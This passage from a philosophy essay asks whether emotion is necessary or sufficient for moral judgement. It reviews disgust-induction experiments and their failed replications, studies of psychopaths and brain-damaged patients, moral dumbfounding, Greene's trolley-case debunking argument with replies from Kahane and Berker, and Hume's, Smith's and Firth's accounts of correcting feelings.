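| McDowell, Wiggins, and D'Arms and Jacobson | A belief that an emotion is merited |
| Kauppinen | A belief about the standards of an ideal judge |

Prinz ranks above Ayer because he identifies the judgement with the emotion, whereas Ayer's theory is mainly about what people do with moral words. If Prinz allowed a dormant sentiment to count as a judgement, he would rank level with Blackburn. The kind person McDowell describes cares about what she sees, but someone can believe that an emotion is merited without being kind. Kauppinen ranks last because a belief about an ideal judge's standards needn't refer to emotion.

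On either of the last two views, the depressed daughter can still make her judgement even if she has lost the ability to feel guilty about her father. On Prinz's original view she no longer makes it, and on Ayer's she has no feeling left for her words to express. Her case is a good reason to think that a moral judgement doesn't have to contain a felt emotion, but it doesn't show whether she could have understood what she owed him if she had never felt anything for anyone.

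## Experiments on whether emotion causes moral judgement

Nobody can run an experiment on a person who has never felt anything. Psychologists have instead made people feel more than they otherwise would while judging, and have studied people who feel less because of psychopathy or brain damage. Jesse Prinz, who identifies moral judgements with emotions, and the philosopher Hanno Sauer think the results support the constitutive claim. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out their argument:

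1. Emotions are necessary for moral judgement.
2. Emotions are sufficient for moral judgement.
3. If emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, moral judgements consist of emotions.

The third premise isn't a truth of logic. Suppose thunder and lightning always occurred together. Lightning would then be necessary and sufficient for thunder, but thunder is a sound and isn't made of lightning. A rationalist could likewise grant that anger always produces a belief that someone did wrong, and that nothing else does, without accepting that the belief is made of anger.

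Prinz treats the last step as an inference to the best explanation, which is more reasonable. But Eggers points out that experiments on sufficiency test whether emotions cause judgements, and a cause is distinct from its effect. If disgust makes a man's verdict harsher, the verdict is not that same disgust. It might be another emotion or a belief, since emotions change beliefs too. A frightened passenger, for example, may overestimate the chance of a crash.

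The two lines of research also concern different emotions. Experimenters usually try to make people disgusted or angry, while researchers who study psychopaths emphasise that psychopaths lack guilt and compassion. Even if both lines of research succeeded completely, they wouldn't have found one emotion that was both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement.

Negative results could be more decisive. If people can make ordinary moral judgements with no emotion at all, Prinz's theory is false.

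### Disgust and harsher verdicts

*Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (Wheatley and Haidt, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on sufficiency. Easily hypnotised people were told under hypnosis that they would feel a sickening pang in the stomach whenever they read a certain word, and that they would forget this instruction. The word was "take" for some and "often" for others. They then read stories and rated how wrong the acts in them were, from 0 to 100. Each person met their trigger word in half of the stories. For example, one story described a congressman who either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed", depending on the version.

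Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, the average rating of acts was 73.9 when the story contained their word and 64.7 when it didn't. In a second experiment, with 63 such people, the gap was smaller (73.4 versus 69.6).

The second experiment also included a story with no wrongdoing. Dan, who organises discussions for a student council, picks topics that appeal to both professors and students. His average rating for moral wrongness was 2.7 without the trigger word and 14.0 with it. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." This comes closest to a moral judgement based only on a feeling, but an average of 14 is near the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale, so most people can't have condemned Dan very strongly.

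In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan induced disgust in more ordinary ways. Across four experiments, participants smelled a novelty fart spray, worked in a filthy room, wrote about a disgusting experience or watched a film scene set in a revolting toilet. They made harsher moral judgements than participants who had not been disgusted, although in the last three experiments this depended on how much attention they paid to their bodily sensations.

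These studies persuaded many psychologists and philosophers, but later evidence has given them much less support. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 experiments with a total of about 5,000 participants. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Experiments | Effect of disgust on verdicts (*d*) |
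|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 |
| 31 published | 0.17 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 |
| Published, after correction for missing studies | −0.01 |

The correction allows for unpublished small studies with disappointing results. Even without it, the effect is tiny. If *d* is 0.11, a randomly chosen disgusted participant will judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other participant about 53 per cent of the time. An experimenter would need around 1,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect.

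The effect looked larger, at 0.37, when experimenters used tastes and smells. In one such experiment, published in 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged much more harshly than those who had water, with a *d* of 1.09. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment eleven times with 1,137 participants, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020). The combined effects were much smaller than the original ones and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one analysis, people judged more harshly after the bitter drink than after water, but not more harshly than after the punch, a pattern that disgust does not easily explain. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, a page in a database of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the experiment.

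In 2016, David Johnson and colleagues ran two large replications of Schnall's writing experiment and found no effect of disgust in people who attend closely to their bodies. Her results had suggested such an effect, which an average across all participants could hide. *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust* (Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka, 2023) also reports no effect on the verdicts of 498 people in Japan, but this is weak evidence because the writing task failed to make them feel disgusted.

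Some of the original effects may not have come from disgust. Landy and Goodwin note that a person seated at a filthy desk may well be annoyed with the experimenter, which is already a moral reaction. Discomfort alone may also make judgements harsher. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly.

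Landy and Goodwin found 13 effects of disgust on judgements of innocent acts like Dan's, with an average *d* of 0.21. The unpublished ones averaged 0.14, which was not statistically significant. So disgust may still occasionally make an innocent act seem slightly wrong, but nobody has shown that it regularly does.

### Feelings about the act itself

The disgust in these experiments was incidental, meaning that its source (a word, a drink or a desk) had nothing to do with the act being judged. Psychologists chose this kind of disgust because something like a bad smell causes the feeling without also prompting a moral thought. People are usually angry because they think someone has done something wrong, so making them angry about a theft would give them a moral thought along with the feeling.

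A sentimentalist can reply that incidental feelings are the wrong thing to test. Indignation at the congressman is about his taking bribes, but queasiness after a bitter drink is about the drink, so there is no reason it should make bribery seem worse. Similarly, shining random lights in people's eyes would not test whether they learn about the world through sight. On a view like Adam Smith's, a good judge would try to ignore incidental feelings, and most participants seem to have succeeded.

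This is a fair defence of sentimentalism, and Landy and Goodwin accept that emotions they didn't measure may drive moral judgements. But people who use this defence can't consistently cite the disgust experiments as evidence for sentimentalism, because if incidental feelings don't matter, the hypnosis experiment never supported it.

It is harder to test feelings about the act itself, but researchers can vary how disgusting an act is separately from how harmful it is. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* did this with someone who goes to a crowded festival while ill. Harm explained about 34 per cent of the variation in how far participants treated the behaviour as a moral matter. Disgust explained about 0.2 per cent, which was not statistically significant, even though people in a pilot study had found the disgusting versions more disgusting. This is one experiment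 about one kind of act, and disgust may not be the emotion that affects how people judge it.

In everyday life, disgust often has little to do with wrongdoing. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* gives the example of a nurse who changes an elderly patient's soiled sheets. People find the scene disgusting but admire the nurse. In the same research, anger was more strongly associated with immorality than any other negative emotion was.

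People who are easily disgusted tend to make stricter moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people, so differences in disgust sensitivity account for about 5 per cent of the differences in severity. But the causation could run the other way, since someone who strongly disapproves of dog owners who don't clean up will probably notice more dog mess. Strohminger also warns against assuming that a lasting trait works the same way as a passing feeling.

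Anger is a more promising candidate than disgust, but if being angry with someone involves seeing them as having done wrong, an experimenter can't make people angry without also giving them that thought. Experiments so far give no good reason to think that raw feeling produces moral verdicts. It is still unclear whether indignation at an act helps to produce the verdict on it, and it may be impossible to separate the two well enough to find out.

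### Moral rules and conventions

To test whether emotion is necessary, researchers need a way to tell whether someone who calls an act wrong is making a moral judgement. They have often relied on a distinction that the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators studied in the 1970s. By the age of about four, children treat hitting a classmate differently from wearing pyjamas to school. They think hitting is more serious, and that it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another school. But they think wearing pyjamas is fine if the teacher allows it. When children explain what is wrong with hitting, they mention that it hurts.

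Shaun Nichols thinks people treat a rule as moral when it forbids something that would upset them anyway. If he is right, people should treat even a rule of etiquette more like a moral rule when breaking it is disgusting.

Nichols tested this in 2002 with examples such as a dinner guest who snorts and spits at the table. Participants considered this more serious than an ordinary breach of manners, and were less likely to think it would be acceptable if the host allowed it. In a second experiment, people who were easily disgusted showed both tendencies more strongly, but they were no more likely than others to call the behaviour impermissible.

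*The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (May 2018) gives several reasons for doubt. The participants may have been responding to harm, because they thought that spitting hurts the other guests. Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2009 that perceived harm accounted for part of the result. They also measured people's sensitivity to disgust two weeks before asking about the dinner guest, so that neither set of answers would influence the other. With this improvement and a much larger sample, they couldn't reproduce Nichols's finding.

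Turiel's distinction also has problems. In 2007, Daniel Kelly and colleagues asked people about physical abuse in military training. Most thought it very bad if the government had banned it, but not if the government allowed it. By Turiel's test, that makes the rule against it a convention, which seems wrong. In *Morality*, Barrett (2026) adds that societies often moralise arbitrary norms, and considers it an open question what, if anything, moral judgements have in common. So failing to draw Turiel's distinction is weak evidence that someone makes no moral judgements.

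### Psychopaths

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include impulsiveness, manipulation, and a lack of guilt and empathy. If people need such emotions to make moral judgements, psychopaths should have trouble making them. James Blair tested this in 1995 with stories like Turiel's, such as one in which a child hits another child or one in which a child talks in class. Many people took his result as proof that psychopaths don't understand morality, but two later studies found much less wrong with their judgement.

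| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair (1995) | 10 psychopaths and 10 other offenders | Say whether acts are permissible, how serious they are and whether they would still be wrong if authority allowed them | The other offenders separated moral from conventional offences in all three ways, and the psychopaths in none |
| Cima and colleagues (2010) | 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people | Judge dilemmas in which harming one person saves several | All three groups had the same pattern, and found harm by physical contact less permissible |
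| Aharoni and colleagues (2012) | 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy | Sort offences into moral and conventional | Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict accuracy |

The psychopaths in Blair's study treated conventional offences, such as talking in class, like moral offences, such as hitting, rather than the other way round. They said talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. They may have been trying to impress, since someone hoping for release has good reason to call everything wrong. In a second study the same year, Blair and colleagues found that psychopaths did rate moral offences as more serious than conventional ones, but still didn't distinguish between them in the other ways.

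Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive to condemn everything by telling prisoners that the community regarded only half of the listed acts as moral offences. Anyone who labelled them all moral offences would therefore get half of them wrong. The result counts against Blair's but only partly supports rationalism, because accuracy was lower among prisoners who scored high on two components of psychopathy, one of which covers missing guilt, empathy and remorse. The task also has a weakness as a test of moral understanding, since a prisoner could do well by knowing what other people think. Vera, who learned to use the word "unfair" without ever feeling resentment, would have passed it easily.

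Maaike Cima and colleagues titled their paper *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. But they tested only 14 psychopaths, so they could have missed a moderate difference, and Michael Koenigs and colleagues did find one on similar dilemmas in 2012. In 2018, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. People with more psychopathic traits made slightly more unusual choices in dilemmas (a correlation of 0.16) and reasoned slightly less well about moral questions (0.10). These correlations are too small to support the idea that psychopaths can't make moral judgements.

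Sentimentalists and rationalists also disagree about what causes the deficit. May points out that psychopaths are easily distracted, overrate themselves and learn badly from punishment. He retells Robert Hare's story of a burglar who beat an old man for screaming, then lay down to rest and woke up to find the police there, which was a failure of prudence as much as of conscience. Nichols's supporters can reply with another of Blair's studies, which found that high-functioning autistic children do distinguish moral rules from conventions. Many of them find it hard to work out what other people are thinking, but they don't lack concern for people in distress. The comparison suggests that concern matters more for drawing this distinction than skill at working out what others think, though it doesn't show that the psychopaths' poor reasoning is irrelevant.

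### Patients with brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, is important for using feelings to guide decisions. People who suffer damage to it as adults often keep their intelligence but show less guilt, shame and compassion.

In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The six differed from the others only in being more willing to approve of sharply upsetting acts that would save more lives, such as smothering a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing a whole group of hiding villagers. They rejected upsetting acts that were merely selfish as firmly as everyone else. Joshua Greene has used results like these to argue that emotion drives the resistance to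 sacrificing one person for several.

Patients with frontotemporal dementia, which can also blunt emotion, give similar answers to such dilemmas. May concludes that people can still make moral judgements when their emotions are blunted, even if some of those judgements are unusual. That seems right, and it counts heavily against the idea that every moral judgement requires feeling guilt or compassion at the time. But it leaves open whether people could make moral judgements without any emotion, because these patients still have plenty of it.

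In 2007, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that the patients refused more unfair offers in the ultimatum game than other people did, whereas cold calculators would have accepted nearly any offer. Koenigs and Tranel attributed the refusals to trouble controlling anger and frustration. Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza argued in the same year that the damage had weakened some moral emotions, such as compassion, and left anger intact. On that account, the patients approve of smothering the baby because they feel too little compassion for it, and turn down two dollars because the offer makes them angry.

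Another possible explanation, unrelated to fairness, is that the patients don't find a promise of two dollars very attractive. In 2009, Laura Moretti and colleagues found that such patients refused unusually often when the money was an abstract sum they would receive later, but about as often as anyone else when the cash was in front of them. Either way, this is better evidence that the patients aren't emotionless than of what they think about fairness.

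Damage in childhood has more serious effects. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered it as infants. Both stole, were violent, and considered social dilemmas almost entirely from their own point of view. Eggers objects that there were only two patients, who also planned badly and had never properly learned the rules. In 2014, however, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared a larger group of patients with early damage to people whose damage came in adulthood. Those with early damage were more likely to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for their own benefit, while those with adult damage rejected these acts, just as other people do.

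The daughter who becomes too depressed to feel anything for her father resembles the patients with adult damage, who had years of normal feeling in which to learn what people owe each other. Someone who had never felt anything for anyone would be more like the patients with early damage. The evidence is therefore stronger that emotion plays a part in how people learn to make moral judgements than that it plays a part each time they make one. Even the evidence about learning isn't conclusive, because early damage disrupts thinking as well as feeling.

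### Verdicts without reasons

In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, tell no one and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this is wrong. When the students gave a reason, such as the risk of a disabled child, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled it out. Many ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, saying things like "I just know it's wrong". Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence for his view that feeling comes before reasons.

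Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman questioned this in 2015. They found that many people accepted that Julie and Mark used contraception, but doubted that siblings could have sex without any harm to themselves or their family. Those people had a reason for their verdict, which the interviewer had refused to accept. Others thought it wrong to break such a norm for fun, whatever the consequences. Once the researchers excluded everyone with a reason of either kind, almost nobody was dumbfounded.

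An interview that Eggers discusses fits this reading. When the interviewer insists that there can't be a baby, the student answers, "Well, I guess the safest sex is abstinence", and so doesn't seem to have accepted that pregnancy is impossible. Eggers suspects that other students stuck to their verdicts out of embarrassment or defiance.

In 2020, Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied to Royzman that people may agree with a reason a researcher offers even if they didn't base their verdict on it. They counted a reason only if participants had also mentioned it themselves and, in later studies, only if participants applied it consistently to other cases. By this standard, dumbfounding reappeared. Royzman's method probably credits people with some reasons they thought of only after reaching their verdict, while McHugh's requires a consistency that few people show on any subject.

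This dispute matters less than one might expect, because even a truly dumbfounded person has shown only that they can't state their reason. Hardly any native English speakers can explain why "a red big balloon" sounds wrong, but nobody thinks their judgement comes from disgust. Barrett concludes from dumbfounding only that some moral judgements don't involve conscious reflection. That conclusion is safe, and rationalists who believe in unconscious reasoning can accept it.

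### Whether the match is an accident

May, one of those rationalists, thinks people usually reach moral verdicts by reasoning, often quickly and without noticing, about what happened and how the agent was involved. If a woman dies because a colleague mistook poison for sugar, people condemn him far less than if he had poisoned her coffee knowingly. They also judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. On May's view, emotions help by drawing attention to such facts. Children especially depend on this because they have to learn about other people before they can reason well, which is how he explains why a lack of emotion harms moral development. William McAuliffe's review *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?* supports him on one important point. People reliably feel emotions only about conduct that affects themselves or those they value, but they judge the conduct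 of strangers all the time.

May's case against the strong sentimentalist claims is persuasive. His positive case is weaker, because sensitivity to intention doesn't distinguish reasoning from emotion. Strawson's example of someone treading on another person's hand showed that resentment also depends on whether the act was intentional. The man who mistook the poison for sugar gets less blame, but he also arouses less anger.

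Sentimentalists have another reply, which none of the experiments on adults addresses. People everywhere condemn hurting others for fun, and almost everyone finds the sight of suffering upsetting even before they know any rule about it. Babies cry when they hear other babies cry. It would be a strange coincidence if the acts we condemn most also happened to upset us independently. Nichols thinks that rules are more likely to survive when they forbid something people already find upsetting. He found some support for this in Erasmus's sixteenth-century handbook of manners for boys, where the rules against disgusting behaviour were much more likely to have lasted.

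A rationalist can agree that the match is no accident but explain it differently. Suffering is bad, reason can recognise this, and creatures that live in groups have also evolved to be distressed by it. Feeling and reason would then both respond to suffering, so they would agree about cruelty even if neither depended on the other. Cases that involve distress or harm but not both would help to decide between the two explanations. People get upset at the sight of surgery but don't condemn it, and they condemn tax fraud although seeing it rarely upsets anyone. Nichols can explain the surgery case, since no rule forbids surgery. Tax fraud is harder for him to explain. He would probably have to say that it counts as a moral offence because people see it as a way of harming or cheating others, which does upset them.

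## When emotion misleads, and how it is corrected

Even if emotion helps to produce moral verdicts, it may make them worse. The best-known argument that it does starts from two imaginary cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them by hitting a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say you may hit the switch. In the second, you are on a footbridge over the track, and the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley but he will die. Most people say you may not push him, although in both cases acting would kill one person and save five.

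Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that justifies the difference. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the death on the side track is only a side effect. But Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a side track that loops back to the main one, where the trolley would go on to kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Hitting the switch then uses that person as a means too, and most people still think it acceptable.

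Joshua Greene (2008), in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, tried to explain the difference rather than justify it. He thinks people evolved a quick emotional alarm against hurting others at close quarters. Pushing the stranger sets off the alarm, but hitting a switch doesn't, so people are free to count lives. In his experiments, harms like pushing produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. This fits the finding that the brain-damaged patients were more willing to approve of smothering the crying baby.

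### The case that feeling is a bias

Greene illustrates his argument with a friend called Alice, who tells you about each of her dates. She praises one person's humour and complains that another is self-absorbed. Then you notice that she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. You can now suspect, without examining her reasons in detail, that they are rationalisations. Greene thinks that many philosophers who defend rights and duties are in Alice's position. Their abstract theories allow us to hit the switch but not to push the stranger, and pushing him is also the act that upsets us.

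Greene finds the same pattern in how people think about aid and punishment. Most people think you must save a child drowning in front of you, even if it ruins your clothes, but not that you must give up luxuries to save children abroad. In 1993, Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people about fining a company whose flu vaccine had killed a child. In one version, the fine would lead the company to make a safer vaccine. In another, the company would stop making the vaccine, although it did more good than harm and no other company could produce it. Most people said the fine should be the same in both versions. Greene thinks anger drives such verdicts. He also thinks we evolved to enjoy punishing people because punishment usually encouraged cooperation, so we want to punish even when it does no good.

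In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Peter Singer (2005) sees no moral significance in the fact that pushing was a possible way to kill someone a million years ago, while diverting a trolley became possible only recently. He concludes that we should stop testing moral theories by whether they fit our considered judgements, because many of those judgements come from reactions like the ones we have to these two cases.

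According to Carnegie Council's *Moral Tribes* (2013), an introduction to one of Greene's talks, he recommends fast, emotional thinking for problems within small groups and slow reasoning for problems between larger ones.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a related case in *Against Empathy* (2016). He uses "empathy" to mean feeling what you think another person feels, and distinguishes it from compassion, which is caring about people without sharing their feelings. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on a few people and leaves out the rest, and we tend to direct it at those who are near or similar to us. One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness on a waiting list for treatment. People who had imagined how she felt were much more likely to move her ahead of children with a better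 claim.

In another experiment, by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people received ten dollars each and some then lost theirs in a draw. Those who had kept their money could give part of it to a loser identified only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave 60 per cent more on average, though they learned nothing about the person from it.

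This is a weak form of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to do more for a particular person than for a statistic. In the best-known demonstration, from 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people the chance to donate to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.17. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the study with about a thousand people and found no difference. They also found signs that journals had published successful studies of the effect and left out others. But the effect may still exist, because the 2023 study asked about hypothetical donations, whereas the original participants gave real money.

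Maier and colleagues suggested that people may be insensitive to the number of victims. Older evidence for this comes from the early 1990s, when William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil-polluted ponds.

| Birds the nets would save | Average offer |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

Respondents were also told that even the largest number was only about 2 per cent of the birds, so some may have thought of all three numbers as small. Still, a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by only a tenth. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and offer an amount based on how the picture makes them feel. If so, feeling explains both why they ignore the numbers and why they offer anything. Someone who felt nothing for birds might be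 more consistent by offering nothing in all three cases, but that would be no better for the birds.

### Intuitive and counterintuitive verdicts

Greene associates emotion with deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and reasoning with utilitarianism. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, argues that the experiments don't support this division. In the footbridge case, the utilitarian verdict happens to be counterintuitive to most people. Those who reach it may have to think harder because they are going against an intuition, whatever theory the verdict fits.

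To separate the two explanations, we need cases where the utilitarian verdict is the intuitive one. One is Kant's example of the would-be murderer, where nearly everyone finds it obvious that you should lie, but Kant says you must not. Greene treats Kant's verdict as a rare occasion when a deontologist followed his theory instead of his feelings. On Kahane's account, it is an ordinary counterintuitive verdict. Kahane, Wiech and colleagues, in *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment* (2012), scanned people's brains as they considered cases where the utilitarian verdict was intuitive and cases where the deontological one was. Brain activity depended much more on whether a verdict was intuitive than on whether it was utilitarian or deontological.

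Kahane also doubts that people who would push the stranger are reasoning as utilitarians. A utilitarian thinks that you are *required* to push him, but most of these people say only that you are permitted to. Kahane predicts that very few of them would push him to save two people, although two deaths are worse than one. People who would push him to save five seem to believe that it is good to prevent deaths and that five is a lot of deaths, which many opponents of utilitarianism also believe.

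Some of Greene's early evidence was also weaker than it looked. He had reported that people took longer to approve of harms like pushing than to reject them, as if they first had to overcome a feeling. But his dilemmas included cases that nearly everyone quickly rejected, such as an architect pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Without those cases, the difference in response times disappeared. In a later experiment, a distracting task slowed down utilitarian verdicts but not the others, which fits Greene's theory better. However, Kahane notes that the task didn't make utilitarian verdicts less common.

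If Kahane is right, slow thinking doesn't favour utilitarianism in general. That removes one reason to distrust deontological judgements, but it doesn't settle whether people are right to refuse to push the stranger.

### What the experiments contribute

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, grants that something like Greene's psychology may be true and asks what would follow. It would be a bad argument to say that emotion produces a verdict and that the verdict is therefore unreliable, because many philosophers think that emotions help us to discover what is right. It would be no better to say that evolution produced the verdict, since evolution also produced our ability to do mathematics. Berker thinks Greene and Singer's best argument is roughly this:

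1. Deontological verdicts, such as the refusal to push the stranger, respond to whether a harm is close-up and personal.
2. Whether a harm is close-up and personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So these verdicts respond to something morally irrelevant, and we shouldn't trust them.

The second premise is a moral intuition, and no brain scan could establish it. Once we accept it, Berker argues, it makes no difference whether the verdicts come from emotion or which part of the brain produces them. He also doubts the first premise, citing a case from Frances Kamm in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, although this seems to be an up-close and personal way to kill someone.

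In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) replies with an analogy. Research suggests that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death penalty cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we need the moral premise that race should make no difference, but it would be absurd to say that the research contributes nothing.

He then describes an experiment with four versions of the footbridge case.

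| How you get the stranger onto the track | People who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 59% |
| You open the trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

People's moral judgements depend on whether you use the force of your own muscles, and hardly at all on whether you touch the person or how far away you are. It is hard to see why muscular force should be morally important.

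Berker is right about the brain scans, and Greene agrees that his own argument could do without them. But experiments can still reveal what our verdicts depend on, as Greene claims. All four versions use the man as a means, so people who think they object only to that have learned that something else also affects their verdicts.

It is less clear what they should do about it. If muscular force is irrelevant, we should give the same verdict on pushing the stranger and on dropping him through a trapdoor, but we could do this by condemning both. Thomson moved in that direction in 2008, arguing that a bystander must not even turn the trolley onto the side track. Greene also found that people's verdicts depend partly on whether the victim is a means or a side effect, which many philosophers consider relevant. And a deontologist can say that utilitarians are the ones who overlook something important,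 namely that the one and the five are separate people with their own lives to lose. The experiment can't settle that dispute. Similarly, the research on juries gives us a reason to remove the influence of race, but not to distrust everything else that sways a jury.

### Whether concern for welfare survives

People who prefer the better total must also think that a death is bad. If that thought comes from emotion, it may be open to the same objection. Singer replies that judging five deaths to be worse than one is a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's axiom that no one's good matters more than anyone else's. He points out that, according to Hume, people have no love of mankind as such, and that we wouldn't expect evolution to have produced one.

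This is more plausible for some parts of the judgement than for others. We know by arithmetic that five is more than one, and we may well know by reason that we should count people equally. But we could count people equally and still not care whether any of them lived. The thought that their deaths are bad at all seems closely connected with sympathy and with parents' care for their children, which surely have an evolutionary history.

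Greene accepts that weighing harms and benefits is probably an emotional process too. He distinguishes emotions that work like an alarm, which we feel as a command ("Don't do it!"), from emotions that work like a currency, through which we feel how much something matters. Berker objects that Greene's only evidence for this distinction is his own experience of thinking about the cases. Even if Greene is right, the distinction gives us a reason to prefer one kind of emotion to the other, not to do without emotion.

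Greene also sees that the debunking could go too far. He asks whether we should feel uneasy about loving our own children more than other children if we do so only because they share our genes, and he leaves the question open. An evolutionary origin can't be enough to discredit a feeling, or we would have to give up our concern for suffering too. That concern survives because most people still endorse it after they learn where it came from, whereas few would defend the view that muscular force matters morally. A rationalist will say that we endorse it by reasoning, but Hume and Smith thought that other feelings could provide much of the correction a feeling needs.

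### Correcting a feeling from within

Hume knew that people sympathise more with some than with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that he thought people have only "limited generosity", which they show more readily to family and friends than to strangers. He still thought they could reach shared moral verdicts.

1. When we see that someone is pleased or in pain, we come to feel some of it ourselves.
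2. We feel more for people who are close to us or like us, so you and I react differently to the same man. My own reaction also changes if I move away or fall out with him.
3. If each of us called him good or bad according to these reactions, we would constantly contradict each other and could hardly have a conversation about him.
4. We therefore consider him from a point of view that anyone can take up, by sympathising with the people he regularly deals with.
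5. We also consider how his character usually affects people, even if circumstances now prevent it from helping anyone. A generous man in prison is still generous, which Hume called "virtue in rags".

Hume remarked that a person may feel more affection for a hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped kill Caesar, without thinking that the servant has the better character. The feeling doesn't always change when we correct the judgement. He compared this to seeing a beautiful face from twenty paces away, which gives us less pleasure than seeing it up close, though we don't say that the face has become less beautiful.

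Adam Smith thought we correct our feelings by taking the view of an impartial spectator. We want other people to sympathise with us, but they can't feel our grievances as strongly as we do. So we imagine how our situation would look to someone who knew the facts and had no stake in it. Our feelings then move towards what that person could share. Smith's method is for judging whether a particular feeling deserves sympathy, while Hume's is mainly for judging a person's character by its usual effects.

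Suppose a man's daughter auditions for the only open place in a youth orchestra, and the conductor chooses another girl. The father is furious and calls the decision unfair. He could take up Hume's common point of view by thinking about how the conductor treats all the young players. He learns that she listens to every audition from behind a screen, and he approves of someone who does this. He could also consult Smith's spectator by imagining a stranger who had heard both girls and knew how the conductor decided. The stranger could sympathise with his disappointment, but not with his resentment, because the conductor's motives were good. The father may stay angry for a while, but he has reason to stop calling the decision unfair.

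This kind of correction can also strengthen a feeling or produce a new one. If the conductor had rejected the girl to please a donor, the stranger would be indignant, and the father's anger would be fitting. If the donor had instead got the father's daughter in, the father would have to imagine being the rejected girl's parent, and he might become indignant, though he would much rather not.

Reason plays a large part in this example. The father has to find out about the screen, and a rationalist will say that when he imagines changing places he is only applying Clarke's principle of equity. Smith himself gave reason some of the credit. He imagined a European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of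 letting a hundred million strangers die to save the finger. Smith thought benevolence was too feeble to explain this. He attributed it to "reason, principle, conscience", but he also said that a stronger love moves us on such occasions, the love of what is honourable and noble. On this account, people's sympathy can be as insensitive to numbers as the bird survey suggests while their moral judgement is less so.

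### The ideal observer

An imagined spectator can share the prejudices of whoever imagines him. If everyone in the town believes that girls shouldn't play the trumpet, the father may imagine a stranger who believes it too. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth tried to describe a judge without such faults. On his theory, an act is right if an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine them all at once, including what everyone is experiencing. He is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being.

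Firth used "dispassionate" to mean that the observer can't have emotions, such as jealousy or personal hatred, that are directed at particular individuals as such. Smith's spectator imagines being the victim and comes to share her resentment. Firth's observer also knows exactly what her experience is like, but he can't be more attached to her than to anyone else. The theory still depends on how he reacts, though, so he isn't a calculator.

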